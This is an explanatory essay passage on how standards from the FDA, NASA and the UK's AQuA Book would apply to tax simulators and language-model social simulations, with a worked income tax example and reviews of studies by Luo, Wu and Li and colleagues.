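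One model can also need separate assessments for different uses. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies V&V 40 to a model of the metal plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. The model has two uses: predicting whether a change to an existing plate, such as a different number of holes, weakens it, and predicting the strength of plates with new shapes. A tax simulator could be credible for predicting the effects of moving a tax threshold but not the effects of a tax schedule unlike any the country has had.

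The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles, but not standalone machine learning. In a hybrid model it covers only the first-principles parts, so in something like the Economic World Model it would leave out the networks that predict household behaviour. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a similar method for AI models in drug submissions. Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the method's seven steps, which also begin with the question, the context of use and the risk.

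### Standards from NASA and the British government

NASA decided to write its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, as Babula, Bertch and colleagues recount in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. The current edition, from 2024, has 43 requirements. It too calls for an assessment of how much a decision depends on the model and what happens if the decision is wrong.

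NASA also distinguishes between a model's limits and its domain of validation. The limits cover all the inputs for which the program produces results. The domain of validation is the smaller range of inputs for which those results have agreed well with reality or another trusted reference. An interest rate of 40 per cent may be within a simulator's limits but far outside its domain of validation.

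The 2024 edition also has separate assessments for the model and for each result it produces, so a poorly supported prediction can be identified even when the model's general rating is good. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a glossary from the company Validas, the ratings run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. For validation, a 4 means that all the model's results compare well with real data across the system's full range of operation. No tax simulator could get a 4, since no country has tried the full range of taxes.

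Complying with NASA's standard doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Many of the requirements are to record whether a check was done, and can be met by recording that it wasn't. The people making the decision then at least know that the check is missing.

The AQuA Book, first published in 2015 after a review of government models, focuses on who checks the work. It requires every analysis to have a commissioner, an analyst, an assurer and an approver. One person can fill several roles in a small project, but the assurer must always be independent of the analyst. The LLM Economist's main experiments would violate the spirit of this rule, because the same language model set the taxes and judged whether workers were satisfied with them.

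The book calls for more checking when a method is new, when a decision depends heavily on one analysis, and when the public could feel the effects. The 2025 edition adds guidance on AI and other "black box" models, which are hard to inspect, and applies the same risk assessment to them. If the risk is high, analysts should reduce the chance of error. If they can't, the government should consider dropping the analysis or transferring the risk. A commissioner who still wants to go ahead should fully understand the risk.

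Even good quality assurance can miss errors, as it did when England's Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25. The department could find the error afterwards because the correct figures followed from a known formula, but no such formula exists for predicting how people will respond to a new tax.

### A new income tax, step by step

Suppose an AI system proposes raising the top rate of income tax from 45 to 60 per cent in a country of ten million people. The country has 100,000 high earners, who each make 200,000 a year and pay the top rate on income above 100,000. The current rate brings in 4.5 billion a year, and the new one would bring in 6 billion if nobody's income changed.

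The finance ministry can go through most of the FDA's steps:

| Step | In this case | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the new rate raise more revenue than the old one over three years? | Yes |
| Context of use | Tax records show current incomes; the simulator predicts how they will change | Yes |
| Model risk | High influence and serious consequences | Yes |
| Verification | Solve a small economy with a known answer; check that all the money adds up | Yes |
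| Validation at current rates | Compare calculated tax with tax collected | Yes |
| Validation for small changes | Predict the effects of past reforms | Partly |
| Validation at 60 per cent | Compare with people in this country who paid that rate | No |
| Uncertainty about known factors | Vary how strongly incomes respond | Yes |
| Uncertainty about missing factors | Estimate the effect of, say, emigration if the simulator omits it | No |

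Whether the new rate raises revenue depends on the elasticity of high earners' incomes. If the elasticity is 0.2, each high earner's income falls to about 187,700 and the new rate brings in 5.26 billion, a gain of 0.76 billion. If it is 0.5, income falls to about 170,600 and revenue falls to 4.23 billion, a loss of 0.27 billion. Revenue stays the same at an elasticity of about 0.42.

Past reforms may not show which elasticity is right. Suppose the country once raised the top rate from 42 to 45 per cent. Incomes would have fallen by 1.1 per cent if the elasticity were 0.2 and by 2.6 per cent if it were 0.5. Bonuses and share prices can easily move high incomes by more than that 1.5-point difference in a single year. The simulator could therefore pass a test on the past reform and still be wrong about whether the new tax raises or loses revenue.

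NASA accepts data from a similar system as a comparison, so the ministry could look at countries that have had a 60 per cent rate. It would then have to show that high earners there had similar opportunities to avoid tax, including by moving abroad.

Even adopting the tax would not fully settle the question, because the ministry still wouldn't know what the old rate would have raised in the same years. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that this missing comparison rules out the usual test of a machine learning model, its accuracy on known outcomes. An engineer, by contrast, can bend an old and a new implant on the same bench until both break.

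The simulator therefore can't be the main evidence for a 60 per cent rate under any reasonable reading of these standards. The ministry could ask a smaller question, such as whether to raise the rate to 47 per cent, which is closer to past experience. It could also give the simulator less influence by using it only to choose among schedules that would be acceptable even if its predictions were wrong.

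Governments have always reformed taxes on weaker evidence than this, and their own models would fail the same test. The standards don't forbid a government to act under uncertainty. A parliament may want a 60 per cent rate because it thinks the rate is fair, however much revenue it raises. But the standards do rule out presenting the simulator's 0.76 billion as an established gain.

### Rules proposed for simulated societies

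Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using populations of language models in policy. They worry about misuse as well as error. A simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government design better services, but also find the most effective way to deport people.

Luo and colleagues' first precondition is that simulations of marginalised groups not be treated as neutral technical results. Past discrimination shapes the data about such groups, so a simulator can match the data perfectly and still present the effects of discrimination as natural behaviour. Luo and colleagues want modellers to check results against what the group reports, gather data with its participation, and state which differences within the group the model can't capture. Without these steps, such a simulation should not play a significant role in policy.

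The second precondition is that the people being simulated should participate. They should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the interpretation afterwards. This could expose errors that specialists miss, such as the assumption that everyone eligible for a benefit will claim it.

Luo and colleagues go further and count any mismatch between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That seems too strong, since people can be wrong about their own future behaviour or have a reason to mislead. If high earners say they will all emigrate under a 60 per cent tax, the ministry should investigate the claim before changing the model.

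The third precondition is accountability. An identified person or organisation must answer for every important choice. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and affected people need a formal way to challenge its use. This requirement resembles the AQuA Book's separation of analyst and assurer, but gives rights to people outside the government. The three preconditions would make errors easier to find and contest, but would not provide the missing comparison data.

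Wu, Peng and colleagues want researchers to limit what they claim from simulations built on language models. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026, first posted in 2025) argues that these models tend to act as an "average persona" and give less varied responses than people do. In one number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 favoured the same popular answers as human players, such as 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often.

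Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether simulated responses varied as much as real people's, and most of those that did found too little variation. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report variation alongside averages, and validate more thoroughly when the question depends on differences between people. If variation is too low, researchers should claim only broad patterns in the population. For the tax proposal, they could then say that high earners tend to work less under higher rates, but not that the new rate will raise 0.76 billion.

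### What emergency planners found useful

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a rare case in which officials changed their procedures because of a simulation with language models. The researchers worked with a university's emergency planners for 16 months.

In their first simulation, 100 students spread rumours online during a lockdown. The planners thought the problem was important but the simulation of little use, because they could not check it. The group then switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during the graduation ceremony, an annual event they could watch.

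A version with 3,000 simulated students showed congestion building well before people reached the exits, and the planners used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers. But at the real ceremony in May 2025, the researchers saw that more than half of those present were family and friends. The worst congestion came from students looking for their relatives, whom the simulation had left out.

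The researchers added the families, which brought the total to about 13,000 people. Three planners judged that the new version matched the way crowds normally left the stadium. In its severe weather scenario, 80 per cent of people left in 23 per cent less time when an unused exit was open. Repositioning the volunteers, one of the planners' first ideas, made little difference. The planners adopted new volunteer guidance and separate procedures for different emergencies, and sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review.

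Li and colleagues conclude that such simulations are most likely to be useful when officials can observe a recurring baseline, control the measures under discussion, and discuss the results in practical terms. They doubt that long-term climate adaptation or national security meets these conditions.

An income tax meets the conditions under which officials find a simulation useful fairly well. People file tax returns every year, the government can change the rates, and revenue is a practical result. But officials can find a simulation useful even if its predictions are wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, planners trusted the simulation of a normal exit, and this made them willing to use it for a bomb threat, when frightened people may behave quite differently. In NASA's terms, that use was outside the domain of validation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real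 emergency and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

### Exploring options or approving them

The planners mainly used the simulation to find options and problems that people could then investigate by other means. An engineer can inspect the unused exit without trusting the simulation, and a tax official can confirm with a calculator that people save tax under the AI Economist's schedule by bunching income into alternate years. Loopholes found in a simulation are therefore often easy to confirm, but finding none shows only that the simulated people didn't discover one.

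Exploring policies in a simulation can still mislead officials, because it may make a good policy look bad and they might never consider it again. They should therefore also examine some policies that score poorly, especially if the low scores depend on a doubtful assumption.

The case for letting simulations help approve a policy comes mostly from medicine. *In silico trials* describes using V&V 40 for simulated trials of medical products, and Pathmanathan calls trials on "virtual cohorts" of simulated patients an emerging method. There seems to be no published argument for letting a simulation approve a national tax by itself. Such an argument could start with small, frequent changes, such as yearly adjustments to tax thresholds. If a simulator's published forecasts for these proved accurate in many countries, parliaments might reasonably rely on it for the next adjustment. That would be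 like using the rib plate model to check a different number of holes. Those forecasts would not justify using the simulator for a 60 per cent top rate.

Officials may start by using a simulation to explore a policy and end up using it to approve one, without ever deciding to. Luo and colleagues warn that a provisional result can gain authority once it enters the official record, and that later modelers may then calibrate their models against it. Suppose the ministry labels the 5.26 billion figure as exploratory, but the budget office needs a number and uses it. The next year, another team adjusts its own simulator until it also gives 5.26 billion. Two models now appear to support the figure, although nobody has compared either with actual revenue.

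The AQuA Book offers a partial safeguard. It requires documentation for every analysis, in which analysts should note whether the analysis has a limited lifespan or is valid only under certain conditions. They should also log each assumption, its effect and reliability, and who approved it. For the tax proposal, the log would include the elasticity of 0.2 used to calculate the 5.26 billion. The ministry could also bar the budget office from using the figure after a set date, and publish the actual revenue next to it as soon as the tax returns are in.
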